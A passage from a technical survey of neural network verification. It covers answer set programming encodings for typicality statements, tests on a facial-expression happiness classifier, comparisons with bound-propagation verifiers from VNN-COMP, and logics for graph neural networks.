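### Encodings for larger networks

The 2022 program was slow mainly because of grounding, the step in which the ASP system replaces each rule with copies that contain values instead of variables. The program's rule for a weighted sum needs a copy for every combination of the incoming degrees. A hidden unit with 17 yes-or-no inputs needs up to 131,072 copies, or about 17 trillion if each input has six possible degrees. Alviano and colleagues report that even a variant of this program performed poorly on networks with 20 yes-or-no inputs and 150 weighted inclusions, although such networks have only about a million possible combinations of input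 values.

Four replacements combine two ways of representing degrees with two ways of enforcing the network's equations. The base encoding has one fact for each possible degree of a unit, such as "Happy is 4/5". The order encoding adds facts of the form "Happy is at least 3/5". A unit with degree 4/5 then has four such facts, for 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, so the solver can find the highest degree by making as many of these facts true as possible. The order encoding also suits the Gödel functions. For example, Happy ⊓ Frown is at least 3/5 exactly when Happy and Frown are both at least 3/5.

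The first approach to enforcing the equations used a custom propagator, which is code that runs during the search and fills in a unit's degree once its inputs have theirs. This solved the grounding problem but missed many easy deductions. The second approach uses weight constraints, which check whether a sum lies between two limits without listing every value it could have. In the example network, suppose the solver has set Cheek to 1 and Frown to 0. The sum is then at least 4, so Happy rounds to 1 whatever the value of Smile. With a weight constraint, the solver can deduce this at once, whereas with the propagator it has to wait for Smile's value. Weight constraints performed better in the tests, so the published times are for them.

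The test networks were fully connected, with random weights, an input layer, two hidden layers and one output. There were ten networks of each size. Alviano and colleagues ran each encoding with 5 and 10 degrees, which correspond to n = 4 and n = 9, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The number of possible inputs ranged from about 10⁷ to 10⁸⁰. The table shows how many of the ten networks each encoding solved, and the shortest and longest solving times in seconds.

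| Inputs | Units | Inclusions | Order, 5 degrees | Base, 5 degrees | Order, 10 degrees | Base, 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 580 | 9 (4–798) | 4 (4–1,639) | 4 (6–1,534) | 2 (6–8) |
| 20 | 100 | 2,360 | 6 (15–70) | 5 (16–34) | 5 (21–30) | 5 (22–150) |
| 40 | 200 | 9,520 | 7 (67–118) | 7 (69–187) | 5 (94–766) | 6 (95–444) |
| 80 | 400 | 38,240 | 6 (298–339) | 6 (415–1,125) | 5 (400–433) | 4 (500–1,330) |

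The order encoding solved 47 of the 80 cases, and the base encoding solved 39. More degrees made the problem harder. The order encoding solved 28 of 40 cases with 5 degrees and 19 of 40 with 10.

Network size mattered less than one might expect. With 5 degrees, the order encoding solved six of the ten largest networks, the same number as for networks with a quarter as many units. The shortest times grew roughly in proportion to the number of inclusions, taking 6 to 8 milliseconds per inclusion at every size. Most of this time probably went into grounding and setting up the problem. After that, the search tended either to finish quickly or to run out of time. With 80 inputs and 5 degrees, for example, the six solved cases took between 298 and 339 seconds, while the other four were still unsolved after 1,800 seconds.

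The verdicts may explain this pattern. The query was T(O) ⊑ I₁ ⊔ I₂ ≥ 0.5, which tests whether inputs typical of the output O have a degree of at least 0.5 in one of the first two input units. (The formula has the output on the left, though the accompanying text describes the converse.) In a large random network, two inputs out of 80 have little influence, so many inputs with the highest output will probably have low degrees in both. If so, the solver needs to find only one of them to refute the query, whereas a proof requires ruling out every input as a counterexample, which is usually much harder. Verification usually aims to establish that a property holds, but the published results do not separate the two verdicts, so they do not show how often the solver completed a proof for a large network.

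For the smallest networks, trying every input would have been faster than using the solver. Ten inputs with 5 degrees each have 9,765,625 combinations. Running a network with 580 weights on all of them takes about 5.7 billion multiplications, or seconds on an ordinary computer. In 30 minutes, the order encoding failed on one of these ten networks and the base encoding failed on six. With 20 inputs, trying every input would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, so the solver has a clear advantage there.

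The computer used an Intel Xeon 5520, a processor released in 2009, so current hardware would shorten these times. But the search grows exponentially, so a machine ten times as fast would not help much. Trained networks may also take less time than random ones, because training may give the weights a structure that the solver can exploit, or more time, because the properties people care about may be true and need a full proof.

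The implementation, valphi, also applies the same activation function to every unit. Alviano and colleagues list support for different functions as the next extension.

### Conditional reasoning over answer sets

In 2025 the same three researchers applied the two-stage search to ASP programs in general. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* pairs an ordinary ASP program with a weighted knowledge base. The program's answer sets replace the network's inputs, and the weights determine which answer sets are typical of a proposition. Propositions are either true or false, with no intermediate degrees of truth. The article reports no experiments on neural networks and no running times.

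Its main example is how Mary and Bob spend Saturday evening. Going to the cinema has weight 40 for Mary's happiness and 10 for Bob's, while having pizza has weight 20 for Mary's and 40 for Bob's. The program allows them to go to the cinema separately but to have pizza only together. For "Mary and Bob are both happy", the framework takes the lower of their two total weights, which is highest when they go for pizza. Typical evenings on which both are happy are therefore typical happy evenings for Bob but not for Mary.

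Checking a statement with T only on the left takes just one call to the solver. The program ranks answer sets by highest sum and puts counterexamples first among ties, as in the program for T(Happy) ⊑ Smile. Two reasoners built on ASP Chef, a web platform for answer set programming, let users run such checks in a browser without installing a solver.

The framework's version of typicality does not keep all the rules of the fuzzy logic. The article claims that entailment satisfies all six KLM postulates, but Cautious Monotonicity can fail. Suppose a program has only two answer sets, with these sums and properties:

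| Answer set | A | B | C | Sum for A | Sum for B | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | True | True | True | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | True | True | False | 5 | 5 | 5 |

S1 is typical of A, so typical As are Bs and Cs. By Cautious Monotonicity, typical members of "A and B" would then also be Cs. But S2 is typical of "A and B", because the lower of its sums for A and B is higher than S1's, and C is false in S2. The published proof assumes that the lower of the two sums is at least as high as the sum for A, when in fact it is at most as high. The result for networks with Gödel functions is unaffected, because there a concept's degree determines both membership and typicality.

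The framework also handles statements with T on the right, which the network encodings do not. It calls the solver once for each concept under T to find the highest sum, and once more to look for a counterexample. The same procedure would work for a rounded network. Take Frown ⊑ ¬T(Happy), which says that frowning faces are never typical happy faces. On the example network at n = 5, the solver would first find that the highest Happy degree is 1. It would then look for a frowning face with that degree and could return (1, 1, 1), which has a full smile, a full frown and fully raised cheeks. The exact Happy degree of this face is 0.998, which rounds to 1, so the rounded knowledge base does not entail the statement.

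## Both methods on one network

In one experiment, Alviano and colleagues applied both model checking and entailment to the same trained network. They trained it to separate happy faces from faces with other emotions, using 8,835 images for training and testing. Unlike in the four-emotion experiment, they did not need altered copies of images to balance the classes. OpenFace again estimated the 17 action units, and they again rescaled its estimates to resemble human ratings, as they confirm in an extended abstract on the experiment.

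This is the all-logistic network with hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, whose knowledge base contains 2,201 weighted inclusions. Its F1 score is 0.831, and with n = 5 it has 6¹⁷ possible inputs, or about 17 trillion. Model checking used the test set of 2,651 images as its sample, including 390 typical happy faces.

The researchers tested two statements at thresholds of k/5:

- Broad: T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14
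- Narrow: T(happiness) ⊑ au6 ⊔ au12

The broad statement requires typical happy faces to show at least one of raised inner brows (AU1), raised cheeks (AU6), a smile (AU12) or dimples (AU14). The narrow one accepts only raised cheeks or a smile, so if it is true at a given threshold, the broad one is too.

| Statement | Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Model checking | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
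| Broad | Entailment | Proved | No answer in hours | No answer in hours | Refuted |
| Narrow | Model checking | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Narrow | Entailment | Proved | Not reported | Refuted | Refuted |

Some entries follow from others. A pass at k = 3 implies a pass at k = 1 and k = 2, and if the narrow statement is refuted at k = 3, it is also refuted at k = 4.

The proofs at k = 1 guarantee only a trace of the expected movements, but no set of ordinary photographs could establish even that. The proof of the narrow statement shows that no input with both AU6 and AU12 at 0 reaches the highest happiness degree, whatever the values of the other 15 action units. The network, at least in its rounded form, therefore needs AU6 or AU12 for a top score, and setting both to 0 in any top-scoring input would lower its output below the top degree.

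### The disagreement at k = 3

The narrow statement passes at k = 3 on the test set, but the solver refutes it over all 17 trillion possible inputs. Each of the 390 typical happy faces in the test set has AU6 or AU12 at 3/5 or more, but the solver found an input with the highest happiness degree and both action units at 2/5 or less.

If the 390 test faces are independent draws, the 95% upper bound on the share of counterexamples among top-scoring happy faces in similar photographs is about 0.8%. This bound is more trustworthy than the one for the four-emotion network because the sample contains no altered copies made to balance the classes.

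Alviano and colleagues attribute the disagreement to testing on a limited set of inputs in one case and searching all combinations of inputs in the other. Rounding may also contribute, because Bartoli and colleagues' program rounds activations only after the trained network has run, whereas Alviano and colleagues' solver rounds the activation of every unit, including the 75 hidden ones. An input could therefore have the highest happiness degree in the rounded network but a lower one in the real network.

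Running the trained network on the counterexample would show whether this happened. The counterexample's inputs are already multiples of 1/5, so any difference in the output would come from rounding inside the network (or from the small error in converting the weights to integers). If the exact happiness output is above 0.9, the counterexample is genuine at n = 5. If it is lower, rounding caused the refutation, and the real network might satisfy the statement. Alviano and colleagues do not mention such a run.

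### Whether the counterexample could be a real face

Alviano and colleagues do not list the counterexample's other 15 values, so we can only judge how plausible such an input is in general. Most inputs the solver considers look nothing like an ordinary face. If we chose one at random, each action unit would have a 1 in 6 chance of being 0, so about 14 of the 17 would be active on average. Only about 1 input in 79,000 has six or fewer active units. The solver isn't required to find one of these simpler inputs, because any violation refutes the statement.

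But the combination that defines the counterexample does occur in photographs. In the four-emotion experiment, one test image had a top happiness score although AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (smile) were both at 2/5 or less. That image satisfied the broad statement at 3/5, so it must have shown clearly raised inner brows or dimples. It came from a different network's test set, so it does not show how the happiness network would score the same face.

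The network receives OpenFace's estimates of muscle activity, so anatomy alone also doesn't determine which inputs are possible. A shadow or a hand over the mouth could make OpenFace output an anatomically impossible combination of 17 numbers, and the network would still classify it. For a system in use, the relevant domain is everything OpenFace might output, which is probably larger than the test set but smaller than the full set of 17 trillion inputs.

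### Forbidding three action units

To exclude some unrealistic inputs, Alviano and colleagues added the strict inclusion au9 ⊔ au10 ⊔ au17 ⊑ ⊥ ≥ 1 to the knowledge base. This fixes the nose wrinkler (AU9), the upper lip raiser (AU10) and the chin raiser (AU17) at 0, which leaves 6¹⁴ inputs, or about 78 billion. The solver then proved the broad statement at 3/5 and the narrow one at 2/5, although the proofs took hours. For the broad statement, 3/5 is also the highest threshold it had passed on the test set. Alviano and colleagues do not report whether the constraint also removes the counterexample to the narrow statement at 3/5.

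The proof of the broad statement also shows where any remaining exceptions are. If the highest happiness degree is still 1 under the constraint, any input that violates the broad statement at 3/5 in the full domain must have AU9, AU10 or AU17 at 1/5 or more. A developer could look for photographs with those movements and run the network on them.

Alviano and colleagues justify the constraint by assuming that the three movements are incompatible with happiness, but offer no data for this. Even if the assumption is true of happy people, it does not justify removing these inputs, because T(happiness) refers to the faces that the network scores highest for happiness, whatever the people in them feel. The network has to handle other emotions too, and a wrinkled nose is a familiar sign of disgust. If the network gave a disgusted face a happiness output of 0.95, a developer would want to know, but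 the constraint would exclude that face from the solver's search. The proof therefore shows only that, among faces without any of the three movements, those with the highest happiness scores show at least one of the four expected movements at 3/5 or more.

In the small example network at n = 5, T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 0 because raised cheeks alone are enough for the highest Happy degree. Adding the constraint Cheek ⊑ Smile ≥ 1 requires every face to smile at least as much as it raises its cheeks. The typical face with the weakest smile is then (0.4, 0, 0.4), whose Happy output of 0.943 rounds to 1, so the degree of the inclusion rises to 2/5. But people who squint into the sun may raise their cheeks without smiling. The new result would not cover them, although the network would still classify them as happy.

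Model checking can test a constraint before the solver uses it. Evaluating the following statement on the test set would list every typical happy face that shows any of the three movements:

T(happiness) ⊑ ¬(au9 ⊔ au10 ⊔ au17) ≥ 1

If the list contained real photographs, the constraint would be too strong. A milder version is also possible:

⊤ ⊑ ¬(au9 ⊔ au10 ⊔ au17) ≥ 4/5

This allows each of the three action units to be 0 or 1/5. It would keep faces with a trace of nose wrinkling, which OpenFace might report by mistake, but would make the domain eight times as large as under the original constraint.

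### Which searches finish

The solver refuted the broad statement at k = 4 in seconds and proved it at k = 1 in minutes, but ran for hours at k = 2 and k = 3 without giving an answer. Alviano and colleagues suggest that the largest k for which the statement holds is 2 or 3, and that searching near this value is harder because the possible counterexamples are much less restricted than at k = 1.

If the highest happiness degree is 1, an input can violate a statement at k/5 only if each action unit on the right side has one of the k lowest values. This leaves k⁴ × 6¹³ possible counterexamples for the broad statement and k² × 6¹⁵ for the narrow one.

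| Statement | k | Inputs that could violate it | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 13 billion | Proved in minutes |
| Broad | 2 | 209 billion | No answer in hours |
| Broad | 3 | 1.1 trillion | No answer in hours |
| Broad | 4 | 3.3 trillion | Refuted in seconds |
| Narrow | 1 | 470 billion | Proved |
| Narrow | 3 | 4.2 trillion | Refuted |

The number of inputs alone does not explain the results, since the solver proved the narrow statement at k = 1, with 470 billion inputs to rule out, but did not settle the broad one at k = 2, with fewer than half as many. The results probably depend on how close the inputs come to the highest happiness degree. When AU6 and AU12 are both 0, the other action units may be too weak to bring the output near the top, which would let the solver discard large groups of inputs together. At k = 4, violations are probably common enough to find quickly.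 In between, many inputs may come close to the top without reaching it, so the solver would have to examine them in more detail.

Alviano and colleagues also trained a network with the same structure on OpenFace's original estimates, without rescaling them. For this network, the solver proved the broad statement at k = 1 in minutes and refuted it at k = 2 in seconds, so the largest k for which it holds is 1. Thresholds are comparable only between networks whose inputs use the same scale, and the original estimates are generally lower than the rescaled ones. A smile that counts as 3/5 after rescaling might count as only 1/5 or 2/5 before it, so the result does not mean that this network accepts weaker smiles.

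Alviano and colleagues found that a much smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 8 units, had similar accuracy. Such a network has 144 connections and 9 biases, which agrees with their figure of about 150 inclusions. Verification was far easier, and the solver could check both statements in a few seconds, even though there were still 17 trillion possible inputs. The researchers had chosen the larger network to match the sizes in their earlier speed tests.

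This is a strong reason for a developer who needs a proof to try a small network first. However, the results would not necessarily hold for the network with 75 hidden units.

With only 17 inputs, trying the possible counterexamples one by one is also a realistic alternative to the solver. Under the constraint on AU9, AU10 and AU17, the broad statement at k = 3 leaves 3⁴ × 6¹⁰, or 4.9 billion, combinations of input values to check. Running the larger network on all of them takes about 10 trillion multiplications, or about 17 minutes at ten billion a second, compared with hours for the solver's proof. Without the constraint, the same check takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which a graphics processor sustaining ten trillion a second would finish in less than four minutes.

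Such a program could fill the gaps in the table of verdicts and run the trained network without rounding the hidden units, so any counterexample would be genuine and need no further check. The program would still miss inputs between the multiples of 1/5. Each additional action unit could also make the search six times as long, so the advantage would disappear for networks with many more inputs.

### Using one method to guide the other

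Alviano and colleagues suggest using model checking to guess the largest k at which a statement is entailed, and then testing that guess with the solver. This avoids starting hours-long searches at thresholds that the sample already rules out. The procedure could work as follows:

1. Check the statement on the sample at each k, and note the largest k that passes.
2. Take a counterexample from the next k up, round its inputs and run the rounded network on it. If it still has the highest possible degree in the class, it refutes entailment at that k without a search.
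3. Ask the solver to check the largest k that passed on the sample. A proof settles the question for the rounded network.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, run the trained network on it to see whether it survives without rounding.
5. If the counterexample is genuine, decide whether the network could receive such an input. If it could, lower k or retrain the network. If it could not, add a constraint, check the constraint on the sample and run the solver again.

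The sample suggests k = 3 for both statements about the happiness network. A photograph that fails at k = 4 is also one of the possible inputs, up to rounding, so the guess is usually an upper limit. The limit is not strict because a face with an exact output of 0.91 might drop out of the top band when the solver rounds the hidden units.

The guess can also be too high, as it was for the narrow statement. The solver's results show that the largest entailed k for that statement is 1 or 2, and only a result at k = 2 would settle which. Without the constraint, the largest entailed k for the broad statement could be 1, 2 or 3.

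How far to take the procedure depends on the purpose of the check. Alviano and colleagues note that some users may be satisfied if the network passes on the sample, even if checking entailment could find counterexamples. This is reasonable for describing how the network treats photographs like those in the test set, where exceptions are probably rare. It is not enough for someone who expects unusual inputs or inputs chosen by an attacker, because even a counterexample that no face could produce matters if the network could receive it.

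## The same question put to other network verifiers

Most researchers who verify neural networks specify a region of inputs and a condition on the output, without using description logics or answer set programming. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition. It finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. For example, a check of local robustness at the face x2 could use all faces within 0.1 of x2 on each input as the region, and a Happy degree of at least 0.5 as the condition.

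*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists three strategies for verifying neural networks. Some tools translate the network into constraints for a logical solver that supports arithmetic. Others relax the problem to an easier one with convex constraints, or enclose the possible values of each layer in a simple shape. The problem is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties, so no known method is fast in every case.

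### How bounds prove a property

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Near x2, Smile lies between 0.7 and 0.9, Frown between 0.1 and 0.3, and Cheek between 0 and 0.1. The lowest possible sum is therefore −2 + 4.2 − 1.2 + 0 = 1.0, so a single calculation shows that Happy is at least 0.731 for all of the infinitely many faces near x2.

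Hidden layers make the bounds less exact, because the tool encloses each activation function between straight lines. If the sum at a ReLU unit ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the upper line overestimates the output by at most 0.05. If the sum ranges from −1 to 1, the overestimate can reach 0.5, and later layers can enlarge it. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool uses branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller parts, or separates the positive and negative cases of a ReLU unit, and bounds each part again. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, but their number can grow exponentially.

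### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total, 3,373 of them in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that briefly searches for counterexamples and then uses bound propagation without branching, solved 1,551.

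The properties include robustness, limits on prediction errors, physical constraints on power grids and the stability of controllers. The table compares some of the benchmarks with the happiness network of Alviano and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Input region | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | Boxes around rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 |
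| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 13,000 | Parts of the input space | 186 |
| ViT (images) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Each pixel changed by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | about 150,000 | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels | 18 |
| cersyve (controllers) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The whole state space | 12 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | All values from 0 to 1 | 100 |
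| *Happiness network* | 17 | 2,201 | All values from 0 to 1 | |

The happiness network is small by these standards, but its input region is unusually large. Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that verifiers deal almost exclusively with small regions around known inputs. Even small regions can be difficult to verify. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks within 1,000 seconds each, although no pixel could change by more than 8/255.

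The competition also shows that a proof's reliability depends on the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues could check each counterexample by running it through the network, but they could detect a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. They counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One of their long-term goals is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

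### Translating a typicality statement

A typicality statement does not fit the standard format directly. T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α fails if some input violates the condition on D and no other input has a higher degree in C. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the query language that the competition is adopting, and its queries can only test whether some input satisfies a list of constraints. A query can include two copies of a network, which is enough to search for a violation of monotonicity, such as two faces where the one smiling more has the lower output. But no fixed number of copies can express the condition that an input's degree in C is at least as high as every other input's.

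One solution is to work in two steps:

1. Compute M, the highest degree in C over all inputs.
2. Enter M as a constant, and search for an input with a degree of at least M in C that violates the condition on D.

The language also gives access to hidden units, so C could be one. For the first step, the verifier can find the maximum by repeatedly testing whether any input reaches a given value. In the example network, the sums for Happy range from −6 to 10, so ten queries, each halving the remaining range, locate the maximum to within 0.016.

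The second step is sensitive to errors in M. If M is slightly too high, no input reaches it, so every statement passes. If M is too low, inputs below the true maximum count as typical. For example, if M is 0.001 below the true maximum of Happy, a face with a Smile degree of only 0.48 counts as typical, and if M is 0.01 below, a Smile degree of 0.10 is enough.

These errors are less damaging when working with the sum before the logistic function is applied. The function is increasing, so the typical inputs stay the same, but inputs differ much more in their sums than in their degrees. A face with fully raised cheeks, no frown and a Smile degree of 0.9 has a sum of 9.4, compared with a maximum of 10, but its Happy degree is only 0.00004 below the maximum. That difference in degrees is smaller than the tolerance of 0.0001 that the competition allows when checking outputs.

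### Comparing two regions instead

The verifier can usually check the statement without computing the exact value of M, by comparing the highest sum among inputs that violate the condition with the highest sum among the rest. The statement passes if the violating inputs have the lower maximum, because none of them is then typical, and fails if they have the higher one. The verifier needs only bounds tight enough to separate the two maxima, so the result is undecided only when they are tied or nearly tied.

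To prove T(Happy) ⊑ Smile ≥ 0.6 this way, one could first run the network on (1, 0, 1), which has a sum of 10. The verifier then has to prove that every face with a Smile degree of at most 0.6 has a sum below 10. This is a standard query over a box (a range for each input), and the highest sum in the box is 7.6. When the right side of a statement is a single input or several joined by "or", the violating inputs always form a box, provided the highest degree in C is at least α.

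The highest output among violating inputs also gives more information than the verdict. Every face with a higher output has the property, whether or not it is typical:

| Property | Highest sum among violating faces | Happy output at that sum |
|---|---|---|
| Smile ≥ 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.9995 |
| Smile or Cheek ≥ 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| Smile or Cheek ≥ 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.943 |
| Smile or Cheek ≥ 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 |

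Typical happy faces have all four properties, since every sum in the table is below 10. But the first row applies only to faces with outputs above 0.9995, while the last covers most of the outputs that would count as "happy". A developer deciding whether to rely on the network would learn more from the output column than from the fact that all four properties hold.

The group's rounded version of typicality is even easier to translate. At n = 5, if any input has a happiness output above 0.9, the typical happy faces are those with such outputs. An action unit rounds to 2/5 or less when it is at most 0.5. The solver refuted T(happiness) ⊑ au6 ⊔ au12 ≥ 3/5, and a single query could show whether rounding in the hidden units was the cause. The query would search for an input with AU6 and AU12 both at most 0.5 and a happiness output above 0.9. If such an input exists, the statement fails for the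 trained network too; otherwise, rounding was responsible.

### The nearest attempts

None of the typicality or verification papers discussed so far reports trying such a translation. Two robustness papers come close, because their methods also search the whole input space and consider only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) checks whether changing a sensitive attribute can change a confident classification. The team used Marabou, an established verifier, on networks of up to 50 neurons. One network predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Marabou took 26 seconds to find a case in which changing the defendant's ethnicity changed a prediction made with confidence above 0.99. Proving that this never happens above 0.999 took 171 minutes. The group's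 solver showed a similar gap in time between refutations and proofs. Athavale and colleagues also used binary search to find the lowest confidence above which a network is robust or fair. This threshold corresponds to the output column in the table above.

Athavale and colleagues' queries contain two copies of the network because they compare pairs of inputs. A typicality statement needs only one copy, so it should be easier to verify for a network of the same size. Marabou is guaranteed to finish only with piecewise linear functions, so they replaced the logistic function with 35 line segments and approximated softmax. The softmax approximation adds almost no error with two classes, but with four, as in the four-emotion network, their formula allows an error of about 0.27 in the highest output, which is far too much for a cut-off of 0.9. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, has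 its own approximations for softmax and the logistic function, and α,β-CROWN also supports the logistic function.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) compute the lowest confidence above which a given change to an image never changes its classification, where confidence is the difference between the score of the chosen class and the next highest score. Their program, VHAGaR, narrows a lower and an upper bound on this value until they meet or time runs out. After three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. In one test of whether blackening a small square could turn a handwritten 2 into a 3, VHAGaR's bounds met. Time could also run out before the bounds on each of the two maxima in a typicality statement met, but the remaining gap would matter only if the two ranges overlapped.

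Searching every input also brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that excluding meaningless images would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally does not exist. The 17 action units, which are named muscle movements, are easier to constrain than thousands of pixels.

### What each kind of proof covers

A proof by answer set programming covers only rounded inputs to a network whose hidden units are also rounded, whereas a successful proof by bound propagation covers every real-valued input in the region, using bounds that enclose the exact activations. Bound propagation does not list inputs, so the computation it needs depends on how tight the bounds are and not directly on the number of values an input can take.

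The guarantee still applies to a mathematical model of the network. Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers treat activations as real numbers, although computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Their language therefore requires users to state explicitly in a query that the verifier may use real numbers. The difference matters for typicality because, in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the logistic function returns exactly 1 for every sum above 18. If several inputs had sums that high, the running network's outputs would make them all typical, while exact arithmetic would select only the one with the highest sum. Comparing sums instead of outputs avoids most of these ties, but the answer then applies to the network in exact arithmetic.

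For the happiness network, the solver's rounded counterexample would be a promising starting point for a verifier. Neither the solver's running times nor the competition results predict how long α,β-CROWN would need for 17 inputs that each range from 0 to 1.

### Graph neural networks as logical formulas

Researchers also apply description logics to graph neural networks. The input to such a network is a graph, such as people linked by friendship or atoms linked by chemical bonds. In each layer, the network adds up the values of each node's neighbors and combines the total with the node's own value. It may then accept or reject each node. This approach treats the nodes as the individuals of the logic and the links as its roles, whereas the typicality methods leave out roles.

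A single layer can count how many of a person's friends are happy. Suppose each person has a Happy value of 0 or 1, and a unit adds up the values of a person's friends, subtracts 1 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for a person with two or more happy friends and 0 for anyone else. A description logic writes this concept as ≥2 friend.Happy. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló et al., 2020) shows that, among the node classifiers that first-order logic can define, the basic kind of graph network can compute exactly those that ALCQ, a description logic with such counting, can express.

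Later work extended the logic to represent trained networks with their weights. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces one such logic, K#, whose formulas can compare weighted sums of counts. To check that every node a network accepts has some property, one translates the network into a formula and tests whether any graph contains a node that satisfies the formula but lacks the property. This test checks a strict inclusion over graphs of every size.

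Because the graphs have no size limit, some of these problems have no algorithm. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024), by Benedikt and colleagues, gives decision procedures for some classes of graph networks and proves verification undecidable for others. Limiting the precision of the numbers makes the problem more tractable, much as rounding does for weighted knowledge bases. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) concerns networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. It includes every problem in P^NP[log], so verifying these networks is at least as hard in the worst case as the group's rounded entailment. Some graph networks also have a readout, which gives every node a total over the whole graph. *Verifying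 Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that verification is still decidable for quantized networks of this kind, though highly intractable.

Other recent work is about how many graphs a network accepts. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) studies how hard it is to count the graphs of a given size, or the trees with a given amount of branching, that satisfy a K# formula. Dividing this count by the total number of graphs gives the probability that the network accepts one chosen at random, a kind of frequency that typicality statements cannot express.

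These logics are two-valued and have no typicality operator. A node either satisfies a formula or does not, so the accepted nodes cannot be ranked by degree. Ranking them by the network's numerical output would not always help. If a node's output is the logistic function of its number of happy friends, each additional happy friend raises the output, so no node in any graph has the highest possible output. T would then select no nodes, and every typicality statement would be vacuously true. If numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, a highest output always exists, so T would at least select some nodes.
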